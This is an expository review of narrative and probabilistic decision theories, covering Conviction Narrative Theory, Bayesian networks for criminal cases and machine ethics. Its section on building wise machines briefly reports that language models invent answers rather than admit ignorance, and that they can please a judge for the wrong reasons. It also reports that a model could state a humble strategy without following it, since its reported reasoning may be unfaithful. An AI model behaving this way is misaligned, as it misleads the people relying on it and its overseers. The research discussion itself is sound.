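The evidence for the economy as a whole comes from texts. Nyman and colleagues counted words expressing excitement and anxiety in Bank of England commentary, brokers' reports and Reuters news, and used the difference as a measure of sentiment. After shocks to this measure in the UK, industrial production, employment and the stock market were weaker for nearly 20 months. Anxious language may partly reflect bad news that has yet to reach the official figures, although a similar study of the 1920s found an effect beyond economic fundamentals. Word counts are also very indirect evidence of the structured representations that the theory describes.

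### Whether stories can do without probabilities

The theory appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with 27 commentaries. Most commentators agreed that narratives matter in decisions but disagreed about whether narratives can replace probabilities.

The statistician Leonard Savage distinguished small-world problems, which have a short list of acts and outcomes, from grand-world problems, in which a person considers every possible act, every coherent hypothesis and all her evidence. Nobody can solve a grand-world problem. In *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, Greco (2023) accuses Johnson and colleagues of a double standard because they reject probability on the grounds that nobody can list every outcome, even though nobody can list every narrative either. The widow chooses between a burglar and a cat only because something has already cut thousands of stories down to two.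 If rules of thumb can give her a short list of stories, they can also give her a short list of hypotheses, to which she can assign probabilities. Greco exempts the digitization experiments from his criticism because they don't depend on this comparison.

Johnson and colleagues agree in principle that both approaches may use rules of thumb, but object that probabilistic theories tend to treat such rules as approximations to an optimal calculation, when radical uncertainty leaves no optimum to approximate. They say that people take most stories ready-made from their society or from memory. People also narrow the search for a story by matching the scale of cause and effect, explaining a large event by another large event and a small one by something else within the same episode. Johnson and colleagues admit that the theory has no detailed account of how people generate narratives.

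Greco seems right about this. Society and memory can supply hypotheses as easily as stories. A social worker might think of two possible histories for the boy's family, one with a single bad year and one with a violent partner who keeps returning. The social worker can then give the first a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3, much as some models of criminal evidence assign probabilities to rival accounts of a crime.

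Johnson and colleagues would reply that she has made those numbers up. They think people can judge that one story is more likely than another without numbers, as someone can see which of two bags holds more black marbles without counting. But a ranking is often not enough to act on. With the values used earlier for the boy, removal is better once the probability of serious harm exceeds 15%. The social worker may be sure that harm is less likely than not, yet not know whether its probability exceeds 15%. She needs at least a rough estimate of that probability, even if nobody could defend it to the nearest percentage point.

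Breithaupt, Hicks and colleagues (2023), in *High-stakes decisions do not require narrative conviction but narrative flexibility*, dispute the claim that people settle on one story. They argue that people keep several possibilities open throughout a decision and benefit from doing so. Johnson and colleagues answer that people can consider several futures, but only one at a time, and then adopt one provisionally. People typically cannot hold several at once and weight each by its probability. The story they set aside still has some influence. In a later digitization study, participants ignored the less likely possibility when they made a prediction, but were less confident when that possibility pointed to a different result.

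This answer is a large concession. The boy's social worker might leave him at home, arrange weekly visits and ask a court to keep the partner away. That plan would be excessive if she fully believed the story about the bad year, and too weak if she fully believed the one about the partner. It makes sense only if both stories affect her choice, and reduced confidence in a single story explains only vaguely how they do.

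Caldwell (2023), in *Conviction Narrative Theory gains from a richer formal model*, finds the theory convincing as a description but wants it precise enough to predict choices. According to the reply by Johnson and colleagues, his extensions would let some causal links be stronger than others and would attach a number for feeling to each element of a narrative. Johnson and colleagues are unsure whether people represent causes as stronger or weaker. They resist the number for feeling because it would bring back utility, the single scale they wanted to avoid, and they prefer emotion because it has several dimensions. As a result, the theory is not yet a mathematical model and cannot yet be simulated on a computer. It predicts patterns, such as neglect of the less likely story, but not what a particular person will choose, so a software designer could not build an adviser from it.

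### Whether people should choose this way

None of this evidence shows that narrative is a good way to decide. In their reply, Johnson and colleagues say they are explaining how people choose, and they doubt that a general normative theory for such decisions is possible. Yet they also make normative claims. They hold that expected value is unintelligible as a standard where no probabilities exist, that narrative thinking is largely adaptive, and that it should be judged by whether the choices it produces are reasonable, since nobody can say which choice is optimal.

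Much of the evidence for Conviction Narrative Theory is also evidence that narratives mislead people. In the forecasting experiments, researchers detect narrative thinking by the mistakes it causes. Nyman and colleagues found that before the 2008 financial crisis, financial texts converged on narratives high in excitement and low in anxiety. Some participants in the digitization experiments were told the probabilities, and for them ignoring a quarter of the possibilities is an error, whatever the right standard is when nobody has any probabilities.

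The case for trusting narratives therefore rests mostly on learning. People revise a story when acting on it goes badly, and groups keep the stories that have led to good results. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge the main doubt, that a story can also spread because it is catchy or because telling it signals loyalty to a group. One of their examples is a conspiracy narrative about a pandemic, which has the same kinds of causal links and analogies as the mainstream account. Learning from experience is especially hard in child protection. An agency that removes a child from home never finds out what would have happened if the child had stayed, so it can keep relying on a bad story about similar families through hundreds of cases.

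### Wisdom as the management of strategies

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) give narrative a smaller role in a later proposal about AI, *Imagining and building wise machines*, an opinion piece in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They treat it as one strategy among several and ask how a person or a machine should choose between them. The paper's eleven authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell and the psychologist Nick Chater, who in his commentary on the earlier theory suspected that people construct narratives after the fact to justify what they do.

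They define wisdom as a set of abilities for dealing with intractable problems, meaning those that optimisation and similar analytic techniques cannot solve. They name seven sources of intractability, which the boy's case can illustrate.

| Source | What makes the problem intractable | Example from the boy's case |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable values | The values in conflict share no scale | His safety and his life with his mother |
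| Transformative outcomes | The outcome changes the preferences that would judge it | After three years in foster care, he may no longer want to go home |
| Radical uncertainty | Nobody can list the outcomes | An aunt who appears in no record offers him a home |
| Chaos | Small initial differences have large effects | A neighbour happens to overhear a quarrel |
| Nonstationarity | The underlying process changes over time | A new drug changes what an arrest for possession implies |
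| Out-of-distribution cases | The situation is far beyond past experience | The agency has never dealt with a family like this one |
| Computational explosion | Finding the best option takes infeasible resources | The agency tries to plan every child's placement jointly |

More computing power would help with the last of these, and more records might help with unfamiliar families, but neither would help with incommensurable values.

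People tackle such problems with three types of strategy. Heuristics are rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst case", which use little information and can for that reason work well where a complex model would fit the quirks of past data. Narratives supply a causal model of the situation. Decision technologies are formal procedures, including the risk scores and expected values that Conviction Narrative Theory had set aside as unfit for radical uncertainty. The strategies often give conflicting advice, and even two proverbs can do so ("look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost"). Johnson, Karimi and colleagues therefore think wisdom depends above all on metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking. It regulates the strategies through three processes:

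- **Input seeking** obtains the information that a strategy needs.
- **Conflict resolution** selects a strategy when several disagree.
- **Outcome monitoring** checks whether the result is plausible before anyone acts on it.

In the article's example, Daphne is a world-class cardiologist who uses risk-scoring algorithms as one input to her decisions. She realises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms, so she asks a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history, which is an example of input seeking. She faces a conflict between "trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts". She considers whether the patient's unusual situation limits the value of her colleague's expertise, decides that it does not, and adopts his view. The article illustrates outcome monitoring with Willa, a mother who normally tells her quarrelling children to compromise but would reconsider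 if one of them were exploiting the other. For Daphne, outcome monitoring might mean noticing that her colleague's plan includes a drug that would be dangerous in combination with one the patient already takes.

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues call the skills she uses perspectival metacognition. It includes knowing the limits of one's knowledge, deferring to people who know more, imagining different ways a situation could unfold, seeing how one case differs from another, seeking out other viewpoints and balancing conflicting interests. Checking one's memory or arithmetic is a simpler kind of metacognition, because there is a right answer to check against.

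Daphne's story makes conflict resolution look easier than it is, because the reader already knows that the junior colleague is better informed, while Daphne has to work that out. If she does it by asking which of them is more often right about patients like this one, she is estimating a probability. If she uses another rule of thumb, she needs a reason to prefer it to the alternatives. Greco's question about where the short list comes from then applies to the rules of thumb as well. The article gives no general rule for answering it, and lists how to formalise wise reasoning as an open question.

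### Building and testing a wise machine

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues think metacognition is the weak point of language models. The models already have some metacognitive abilities, such as sorting mathematics problems by solution method and, on easier problems, telling whether a step went in the right direction. But they often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and they misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. The studies cited for these failings date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

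Ordinary training adds to the difficulty by rewarding a model's outputs and largely ignoring how the model reached them, so a model can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. The article suggests two changes. Developers could first train a model to recognise which strategy a situation calls for, such as when to be humble, and then train it to carry that strategy out. Or they could have the model state both its strategy and its answer, and reward it only when the combination is right. The second approach is weakened by a problem the article notes elsewhere, which is that the reasoning a model reports is often unfaithful to what produced the answer. A model could therefore learn to state a humble strategy without following it.

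Training may not be enough, and the article also lists more speculative changes to a model's design. One would pause the system whenever its confidence fell below a calibrated threshold and make it try again or seek outside verification. Another would label sources by reliability and revise the labels by Bayesian updating. Both would use probability to judge when the system's own reasoning is unreliable.

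Johnson, Karimi and colleagues would rather give machines good strategies for handling conflicting values than try to identify the right values. One candidate is a bias towards inaction, under which a system holds back from an action that risks harm according to any of several conflicting norms. They add that such a strategy needs metacognition to regulate it, including knowledge of the conflicting views. The bias suits a machine that might otherwise do something drastic by itself. It is less suitable for advice about the boy, because removing him and leaving him at home both risk harm under some norm. If inaction means leaving him at home, the rule implicitly favours family rights.

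Existing tests of metacognition in AI mostly measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. To test for wisdom, the article proposes starting with tests psychologists already use on people. A participant reads a detailed social dilemma and reflects on what should happen next, and trained raters score the reflection against criteria fixed in advance. Models would get new variants of the dilemmas, so that they couldn't repeat answers from their training data, along with problems an AI agent might face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Other models could do the scoring if their scores agreed with those of human raters. Such a test can assess reasoning as well as conclusions, which suits problems without a right answer. But it might also reward humble wording, which language models produce easily. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues say that no benchmark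 can replace experience in the world, so developers should introduce such systems slowly.

The article reports no system built to this design and no test of one, though such systems may have been built since. It describes partial precedents. Hills (2025) found that asking a model "could you be wrong?" prompts it to bring up possible errors and biases. A system called MIRROR separates a component that produces an inner monologue from one that talks to the user, and MUSE estimates its own chance of succeeding at a task. Researchers have applied such techniques to choosing software tools, recognising sarcasm and surviving a simulated zombie apocalypse. None of the applications the article lists involves advising a person whose values conflict.

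## Crime scenarios inside Bayesian networks

Greco objected to Conviction Narrative Theory on the grounds that anyone with a short list of stories can also give each story a probability. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law, many of them at the Dutch universities of Groningen and Utrecht, have worked out in detail how to do this for criminal cases. Forensic experts tend to report probabilities, while judges and jurors tend to make sense of a case through stories. To connect the two, Vlek, Prakken and colleagues (2014), in *Building Bayesian Networks for Legal Evidence with Narratives*, use stories to choose what goes into a probabilistic model, and use the model to guard against accepting a false story because it is persuasive.

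### A network with three nodes

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events, called nodes, with arrows between them and a table of probabilities for each event. An arrow from one event to another means that the second event's probabilities depend on whether the first happened. Vlek and colleagues give an example with three events: a suspect left fingerprints at a crime scene, the laboratory mixed up its samples, and the laboratory reported a match. Arrows run from the first two events to the third because both affect the chance of a reported match.

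The fingerprints and the mix-up have no incoming arrows, so each needs only one probability, 0.2 for the fingerprints and 0.001 for the mix-up. The match needs four:

| Probability of a match | Suspect left fingerprints | Suspect left none |
|---|---|---|
| No mix-up | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Mix-up | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The probability of any combination of events is the product of one number from each table. Fingerprints, no mix-up and a match together have a probability of 0.2 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.1996. The probabilities of all the combinations that include a match add up to about 0.2004. By Bayes' rule, a match raises the probability that the suspect left fingerprints from 20% to 0.1996 ÷ 0.2004 ≈ 99.6%.

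If the laboratory then admits that it mixed up the samples, a match is equally likely whether or not the suspect left fingerprints, so the probability that he did goes back to 20%. News of a mix-up changes this probability only after a match has been reported, because the mix-up and the suspect's having left fingerprints are then competing explanations of the match.

The arrows also reduce the number of probabilities people have to supply. Listing the probability of every combination of 51 true-or-false events would take more than two quadrillion numbers. In a network, each event needs numbers only for each combination of the events that point directly to it.

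### Tying the events of a story together

Vlek and colleagues give each scenario its own node, which represents the whole story and has an arrow to every event in it. In their burglary scenario, a man wants to steal something, breaks into a house and takes some items. If the story is true, all its events happened, so each has a probability of 1. If the story is false, some of the events may still have happened, and the modeller has to estimate the probability of each.

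Nobody observes the scenario node directly. Evidence for one event makes the scenario more probable, which makes its other events more probable too. Suppose the burglary scenario has a probability of 10%, and that the break-in and the theft are certain if the scenario is true and each have a probability of 5% if it is false. Both events then start at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5%. If the police establish that the man broke in, the probability of the scenario rises to 0.1 ÷ 0.145 ≈ 69%, and that of the theft to 0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × 0.05 ≈ 71%, although the police have no direct evidence of the theft.

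The scenario node also prevents the simplest form of the conjunction fallacy, because a whole story can never be more probable than any of its events. But the modeller chooses the story's initial probability, and the method does not require her to lower it when she adds more detail.

The method has four steps. First, the modeller collects the scenarios, which she must already have from the police investigation or elsewhere. She then "unfolds" each one, starting from a bare outline and adding detail where it helps connect the story to evidence. She leaves an event alone if any evidence bears on it directly. Otherwise, she asks whether evidence exists, or could turn up, for the details of how it happened. "He broke in" might become a subscenario in which he smashed a window and climbed through. A subscenario has the same structure as a scenario, with its own node at the top, and adding one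 doesn't change the tables she has already filled in.

Someone building a network may not know whether an intruder smashed a window, forced a door or picked a lock. She can include these small variations in one story by giving the window a probability of 1/3, the door 1/2 if the window was not smashed, and the lock 1 if neither happened, which makes all three equally likely.

In the third step she merges the scenarios into one network. Events that occur in several scenarios appear only once, and an extra node prevents two rival scenarios from both being true. Finally she adds the evidence. Each item has a node for its accuracy, since laboratories make mistakes and witnesses lie. All of a witness's statements share one accuracy node, so evidence against one statement weakens the others.

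### The Anjum murders

On 24 December 1997, a timber dealer told the police that there was a dead body at a boarding house in the Dutch village of Anjum. The dead man, Leo de Jager, did odd jobs there for the owner, Marjan van der E., and a court convicted her of killing him. The legal scholars Hans Crombag and Han Israëls later reinvestigated the case and found that the evidence fitted better if the killer was the timber dealer, whom they called by the fictitious name Evert Beekman.

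Crombag and Israëls described four scenarios, and Vlek and colleagues modelled two of them. In both, Marjan drugged Leo so that he would sign a contract making him the front for a cannabis operation in her barn, and the killer feared that Leo would talk to the police. In the first scenario, Marjan killed him and Beekman helped her move the body. In the second, Beekman killed him late in the evening, while Marjan and a guest called Waanders were out walking their dogs.

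No evidence bore directly on the event "Marjan drugged Leo", so the modelers unfolded it into more specific events: Marjan had access to the sedative Temazepam, she gave it to Leo along with alcohol, and both ended up in his blood. They could then link the empty medicine strips from her kitchen to one of these events and the toxicology report to others. After building the network, they entered the evidence bit by bit.

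| Evidence added at each step | Marjan killed Leo | Beekman killed Leo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Beekman's testimony | 4% | about 0% |
| Marjan's denial | 4% | about 0% |
| Police suspicion about the cannabis | 17% | about 0% |
| Leo's signature, the false contract, the accountant's testimony | 73% | 1% |
| Evidence that Marjan drugged Leo | 93% | 1% |
| Blood, the body, the autopsy | 99% | 1% |
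| Waanders's statements | 94% | 5% |
| No trail of blood in the hallway | 25% | 74% |

Beekman told the police he saw a trail of blood in the hallway. The forensic team easily found other blood there, but no trail. In the first scenario, Marjan dragged the body through the hallway by herself, which should have left a trail. The missing trail therefore counts against that scenario and makes Beekman a less credible witness. It changes the odds between the two suspects by a factor of roughly 55.

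Before entering Waanders's statements, Vlek and colleagues temporarily removed Beekman's testimony. The probability that Marjan was the killer fell from 99% to 63%, and the probability that it was Beekman rose to 37%. Much of the case against her therefore depended on the word of the other possible killer. A judge could learn this from the network without trusting its exact figures.

The stories helped identify relevant evidence. For example, Waanders's remark about walking the dogs seems trivial until one considers that Beekman might have killed Leo during the walk. Starting from an outline also made a large network easier to keep track of.

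Vlek and colleagues hope that formal comparison will expose a good but false story. The Anjum study cannot show that it does, because nobody knows for certain who killed Leo. Vlek and colleagues used only Crombag and Israëls's book and another analysis based on it, so they acknowledge that reaching the same conclusion is no surprise.

They also had to guess many of the numbers. Forensic reports supplied a few, such as a chance of much less than one in a million that the blood in the hallway came from another random person. But no report gives the probability that Marjan had a cannabis operation if her scenario is false (they chose 0.05), or that she killed Leo without any fear of his talking (0.001). They used a verbal scale to translate phrases such as "very unlikely" into probabilities. For the probability that a drugged Leo would sign the form if the scenario were false, their text gives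 0.9 but their table gives 0.6. They gave both scenarios the same initial probability, 0.001, to avoid prejudging either suspect.

A sensitivity analysis shows how much a result changes when a doubtful number changes. Vlek and colleagues report one for the probability that Leo would have signed without drugs, and values between 0.1 and 0.5 gave the same result to two decimal places. Varying the probability of finding a trail of blood if Marjan had dragged the body would have been more useful, because the final result depends heavily on it. Vlek and colleagues warn that precise figures create an illusion of objectivity, and they offer their method as a way for judges to organise their own subjective view of a case.

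Floris Bex had analysed the same murder without numbers, by combining stories with arguments for and against each part of them. His approach lets someone challenge the general rule behind a step in a story, such as "someone who needs money will break in". The network represents that rule only as an arrow with a probability table, and users can't enter evidence against an arrow. But one of Bex's measures counts the items of evidence for each story, so it gives Waanders, who kept changing her statements, as much weight as the accountant, whom Vlek and colleagues considered reliable.

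### Scenario schemes and a report for the judge

Judges who cannot understand a network would in effect leave the verdict to whoever built it. *A method for explaining Bayesian networks for legal evidence with scenarios* (Vlek, Prakken and colleagues, 2016) therefore proposes turning the network back into stories. To allow this, the modeller builds each story from a scenario scheme, a template for a type of crime. A murder scheme has places for a motive, an opportunity, the killing and the death, and each arrow between them is labelled "causal" or "temporal".

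Schemes also provide a way to represent the quality of a story. Pennington and Hastie, whose Story Model underlies much of Conviction Narrative Theory, held that a good story is complete, consistent and plausible. Vlek and colleagues define each of these for a network:

- **Completeness.** Every event in the story has a place in the scheme, and every place in the scheme has an event.
- **Consistency.** No set of events in the story has a zero probability of all being true. Jane cannot be both at the cinema and at Mark's home at eight o'clock, so a story that contains both events has a probability of 0.
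- **Plausibility.** An event is as plausible as its probability before anyone enters evidence, and a link between two events is as plausible as the probability of the second given the first. Anything at or below 0.01 counts as implausible.

The modeller can decide how plausible an event is and work back to the number to enter in the table. Suppose the modeller sets the probability of one man killing another at 0.01, and the only scenario that includes the killing has a probability of 0.001. The killing is certain if the scenario is true, so its probability if the scenario is false must be (0.01 − 0.001) ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.009.

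Completeness is the most questionable of the three measures. If a modeller has only "Jane stabbed Mark, Mark died", she has to fill the gaps, perhaps with a fight and a knife that Jane was carrying. With a different scheme, she might add that Jane was defending herself. Filling the gaps can bring useful alternatives to mind, but the additions are guesses, and some people kill for no motive that anyone discovers. Requiring every story to have all its parts favours details that make a story more convincing but less probable.

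The method turns a story into text by starting with the events that no other event in the story points to and following the arrows. It writes "then" for a temporal link and "therefore" for a causal one, as in "Then Jane stabbed Mark. Therefore, Mark died." It joins two causes with "and", or with "or" if they are rival explanations, as the fingerprints and the mix-up were. The report presents each story with its probability before and after the evidence, a verbal rating of how strongly each item of evidence supports it, and a list of its implausible parts. An implausible part that no evidence supports is called an "evidential gap". In the alternative story, where Jane dropped the knife and Mark died by falling on it, both the fall and its fatal result are gaps.

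Vlek and colleagues tried the method on a real appeal. A man they call Adam had been found guilty of helping Bert move the body of Chris, whom Bert had killed. Adam's DNA was on the body. They considered three explanations and assigned a probability to the DNA match under each: Adam helped carry the body (0.99), Bert moved it alone and the DNA came from a couch (0.1), or Bert moved it alone, wrapped in a blanket Adam had slept under (0.9). These numbers are their interpretation of what the court had expressed in words. With all the evidence entered, the story in which Adam helped has a probability of 53%, the couch story 12% and the blanket story 29%. The appeal court acquitted Adam, and Vlek and colleagues find that their figures fit its decision.

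The verbal ratings are less helpful. Each is based on a story's probability after the evidence divided by its probability before. All three stories started at 0.001, so the ratios are about 530, 118 and 291, and any ratio between 100 and 1,000 is labelled "strong". A judge would read that the evidence strongly supports three stories, of which at most one can be true. Support for a story that starts at 0.001 can never be rated "very strong", because that label requires a ratio above 1,000 and no probability can exceed 1.

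The extracted text could also mislead. One story ends with Bert moving the body, and another with Bert moving the body in a blanket. Read literally, the report gives the more detailed story more than twice the probability of the plainer one, which is impossible. The network doesn't contain this error because it treats the two stories as mutually exclusive, so the plainer story must mean that Bert moved the body without a blanket. Vlek and colleagues left to later research the question of whether such a report would give judges and jurors any insight.

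### The missing story

Every comparison of stories depends on which stories are in it. Suppose investigators are considering scenarios A and B. A has an initial probability of 0.01 and gives the evidence a probability of 0.6. B has an initial probability of 0.03 and gives the evidence a probability of 0.1. If one of them must be true, the probability of A is

(0.01 × 0.6) ÷ (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.03 × 0.1) = 0.006 ÷ 0.009 ≈ 67%.

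But the initial probabilities add up to only 0.04. The remaining 0.96 belongs to "something else". Suppose the evidence would be very surprising in that case, with a probability of 0.005. The probability of A then becomes

0.006 ÷ (0.006 + 0.003 + 0.96 × 0.005) = 0.006 ÷ 0.0138 ≈ 43%.

Scenario A is still twice as probable as B and the most probable of the three. But it is now more likely to be false than true, which matters a great deal to someone accused of it.

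The 0.005 is hard to estimate because the investigators would need to know how well the stories they haven't thought of fit the evidence. If that number were 0.001, A would have a probability of about 60%, and if it were 0.02, about 21%. Even if almost every unlisted story fits the evidence badly, a single one with an initial probability of 0.005 that gives the evidence a probability of 0.9 would contribute 0.0045, nearly all of the 0.0048 that "something else" contributes here.

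Vlek and colleagues first describe the merging step as requiring exactly one scenario to be true, but their Anjum network requires only that at most one is true. This is why both scenarios could start at 0.1%. If exactly one had to be true, they would have started at 50% each. Allowing for both to be false is more cautious, but the network still does not model the other two scenarios that Crombag and Israëls described, let alone those that nobody described.

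Such methods are hard to check on real crimes because the true probabilities are unknown. In *Using Agent-Based Simulations to Evaluate Bayesian Networks for Criminal Scenarios*, Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by simulating a world whose inhabitants sometimes commit crimes. They recorded how often each event happened and checked two kinds of network against those frequencies. They built one kind by hand from scenarios, and an algorithm built the other from the simulation's statistics. Both kinds reflected the true frequencies well for most combinations of evidence.

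Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Methods for Scenario Reasoning using Bayesian Networks*, used a simulation to test how networks perform when they leave out a possible scenario. They compared four methods of building the networks on five criteria, which covered how well a network represented the simulated world and how much computation it needed. All four did well when the network contained every scenario, but when it did not, some gave the scenarios inaccurate probabilities. One method, which did well in both settings, treats a scenario as a conjunction of events that is true when all of its events are. It probably does well in both because every other combination of events keeps its own probability, so the modeller doesn't have to force the listed scenarios to cover every possibility.

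This is good evidence that the choice of method matters and that some networks make the missing-story problem worse than necessary. It does not help anyone find the missing story. In a simulation, the researchers know what they have left out, and an event missing from a network has no probability in any combination. In the boy's case, a network with one story about a bad year and another about a violent partner would not include the aunt until somebody mentioned her.

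### From what happened to what it counts as

Even if a network gives a 95% probability that a suspect killed a victim, this doesn't show that he is guilty of murder, because murder is a legal category and the network has only assessed an event. In *Building a Stronger Case*, Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues (2024) add the missing step, which lawyers call qualification. They design standard pieces of network for legal facts and connect them to the events of a story through "counts-as" rules. In Dutch law, for example, an intentional killing counts as murder if the killer planned it beforehand.

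Van Leeuwen and colleagues use a case study to demonstrate how a Bayesian network containing crime scenarios can show whether a story completes one or more legal facts. A story with strong evidence may still not meet the legal requirements, for example if the evidence suggests that the suspect caused the death but not that he planned it. The researchers think judges and lawyers could use the networks to decide which stories to investigate further.

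This brings values into the network only where the law has already settled them. Legislators decided that planning makes a killing worse, and the rule encodes their decision. Such a rule works well when its conditions are facts. But suppose a network gives a probability of 90% that the boy's mother left him alone overnight. Whether this counts as neglect may depend on a phrase such as "reasonable care", and two judges who agree on everything that happened that night can disagree about what that phrase requires. A modeller could enter a probability of 0.6 that it counts as neglect, but it would be unclear whether the number represented uncertainty about the law, how judges will rule or what parents owe their children. Even if it were certainly neglect, that would not settle whether to remove him.

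A court also needs a threshold for convicting, which depends on values, as the threshold for removing the boy did. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

### Whether a whole case fits into a network

Probabilities for single items of forensic evidence, such as a DNA profile, are routine, but extending them to everything in a case is more controversial. One practical objection is that judges and jurors, who have the authority to assess all the evidence, usually lack the skill to build a probabilistic model. *Events and identity in probabilistic models of legal evidence* sets this objection aside and asks whether modelling a whole case is possible even in principle. Several existing models suggest that it is. Joseph Kadane and David Schum analysed the evidence against Sacco and Vanzetti in 1996, and others have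 modelled the Anjum murders, a killing at Simonshaven in the Netherlands and a Dutch supermarket robbery.

One obstacle is the reference class problem. Vlek and colleagues acknowledge that a suspect's initial probability of guilt depends on whether the modeller treats him as a resident of the neighbourhood, the city or the country, and that no choice is neutral. Defenders can reply that judges face the same choice when they reason without numbers, and that a network at least makes the choice visible so that others can challenge it. This is a fair reply to the charge that the numbers are subjective, but it depends on people being able to supply numbers that express what they believe.

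Van Leeuwen and Hampson (2026), in *Casing the Joint*, tested this assumption on themselves with a network for the supermarket robbery. It has 51 nodes, 23 of them for evidence. They agreed on all the probabilities, then checked whether the evidence had the weight they expected in the network. Their main measure was the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an item of evidence if the defendant is guilty, divided by its probability if he is innocent. A ratio of 1 means that the item makes no difference.

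Several results surprised Van Leeuwen and Hampson. The defendant owned a gun that partly resembled the robber's, but it was gold and the witnesses remembered a silver one. Together, all the evidence about the gun had a ratio of 1. One witness said she saw a tattoo on the robber's neck, and the defendant has none. If she was right, he must be innocent, but her testimony had a ratio of 0.96 and so hardly helped him. The strongest evidence, with a ratio of 141, came from a witness who at first recognised only the robber's accent. After learning who the defendant was, she decided that the robber had been her former partner. Van Leeuwen and Hampson thought her evidence should count for much less.

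The network did handle overlapping evidence well. The make of the defendant's car matched the robber's, which raised the probability of guilt from 73% to 87%. Two further items about the car had likelihood ratios of 12 and 14. Multiplying these ratios, as if the items were independent, would raise the probability to about 99.9%. The network raised it only to 89%, because all three items concern the same car. People who weigh each item separately can easily count the same evidence several times.

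Van Leeuwen and Hampson also calculated the probability of guilt for every combination of 16 items of evidence. The number of items favouring the prosecution was a poor guide to this probability, which could be as low as 20% even when 13 of the 16 did. But two sets of six items each kept it at 50% or more whatever the other ten showed, even if the car did not match and a witness saw a tattoo. They considered this a flaw and planned to change the numbers.

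Whenever the network disagreed with the modellers' overall impression, they assumed that they had filled in a table wrongly. They concede that the impression could have been wrong instead, since people often reason badly about probabilities. This is the most serious difficulty for the method, because the point of formalising a story is to correct a mistaken impression, such as the belief that Marjan must have killed Leo. Modellers who adjust the tables until the result matches what they already thought can no longer use the network to correct their impression, but if they never adjust the tables, they have to accept results based on numbers they don't believe.

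The robbery shows how much can depend on this choice. Van Leeuwen and Hampson started from a 0.01% probability of guilt, a rough estimate based on the number of men in the area who own guns. The evidence other than the witness's late recognition of her former partner raised this to 78%, with the defence's evidence included. Adding the recognition raised it to 99.8%. If a court required 91%, it would convict him only with the recognition included.

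## Hypothetical retrospection: judging a choice from each of its possible outcomes

A court that convicts on strong evidence may later learn that the defendant was innocent. The judges could still defend the verdict by pointing to what they knew at the time. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson based hypothetical retrospection, a procedure for making moral decisions, on this kind of defence. A person considers the main possible outcomes of each option, imagines looking back from each outcome, and asks whether she could still defend her choice given what she knew when she made it. She should choose an option that she could defend whichever outcome occurs.

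The decision-maker judges by her present values, even if she expects them to change. Only a flaw in the decision itself counts, not feelings of regret, because people also regret things they could not have foreseen. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, call the discovery of such a flaw "negative retrospection". They turned Hansson's procedure into a computer program because few machines that reason about ethics allow for uncertain outcomes. They cite *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey by Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) of 49 papers describing 48 machines that reason about ethics.

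### An apple or a coin toss

In Hansson's example, a person can take an apple or toss a coin. Heads wins a holiday in Hawaii and tails wins nothing. If she tosses and wins, she has the best outcome and nothing to defend. If she tosses and loses, she has the worst outcome, but she can say that she had a good chance of something far better than an apple. If she takes the apple, she has to admit she passed up that chance. Only the toss is defensible from all its outcomes, so she should toss.

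Hansson prefers this reasoning to expected value because nobody can say how many apples a holiday is worth. Offering 1,001 apples instead of 1,000 would hardly make the apples more tempting. But expected value doesn't require an exact figure here, because the toss is better as long as the holiday is worth more than two apples, which nobody doubts.

Whether someone can defend the gamble after the coin lands tails also depends on the odds. Someone who gave up an apple for a one-in-a-billion chance of a holiday could not say that she had a good chance. She still has to judge how large a chance is large enough, a threshold that can be calculated using expected value.

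### Arguments that attack one another

The program describes a situation as a list of facts that are true or false, such as "she has an apple" and "she has gambled". Each action leads to one or more branches. A branch is a sequence of events, and each event changes one fact with a given probability. Users without exact probabilities can enter words instead, such as "probable", which stands for 75%, give or take 12 points.

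Moral information takes two forms, utility classes and forbidden states. A utility class is a group of numerical values with the same level of importance. Any value in a higher class outweighs every value in a lower one, so a designer can put the holiday in the top class and the apple in the class below without deciding how many apples a holiday is worth. A forbidden state is a fact that a moral rule prohibits, such as "she has gambled" for someone who thinks gambling is wrong.

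For each branch, the program generates an argument that the action was acceptable even though it led there. It then looks for attacks from the arguments for other actions. An attack succeeds if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Did the branch turn out worse, according to some moral principle, than the attacker's branch?
- Did the action have worse prospects, according to the same principle, than the attacker's action?

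If the coin lands tails, someone could object that the apple would have been better than nothing. Using the second question, the person can reply that the toss had better prospects in the top utility class, so the objection fails. She could not defend taking the apple in the same way in the branch where the coin lands heads.

An action's acceptability is the total probability of its branches whose arguments withstand every attack. The program looks for an action with an acceptability of 1. If there is none, it treats the situation as a moral dilemma and picks the action with the highest acceptability.

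Kolker and colleagues use an argumentation framework, which is a set of arguments with a record of which ones attack which. They take the idea from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, who also gave rules for working out which arguments a reasoner may accept. Under those rules, an argument can survive an attack if another argument defeats the attacker. Kolker and colleagues leave these rules out, so a successful attack always stands.

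### The autonomous library

Kolker and colleagues tested the program on a case they devised. The night before an exam, a student searches a university's automated library for something to revise from. The system has data showing that all the other students, who started revising a month ago, borrowed the same book. It can use this data to recommend the book, or ignore the data. If it recommends the book, the other students might feel unfairly treated if they found out.

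If the system recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student uses it. The chance of passing is 70% with the book and 30% without it. There is also a 5% chance that the other students find out. These possibilities make eight branches. In the most likely one, the student uses the book and passes, and nobody finds out (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.399). Ignoring the book has two branches, with a 30% chance of passing and a 70% chance of failing.

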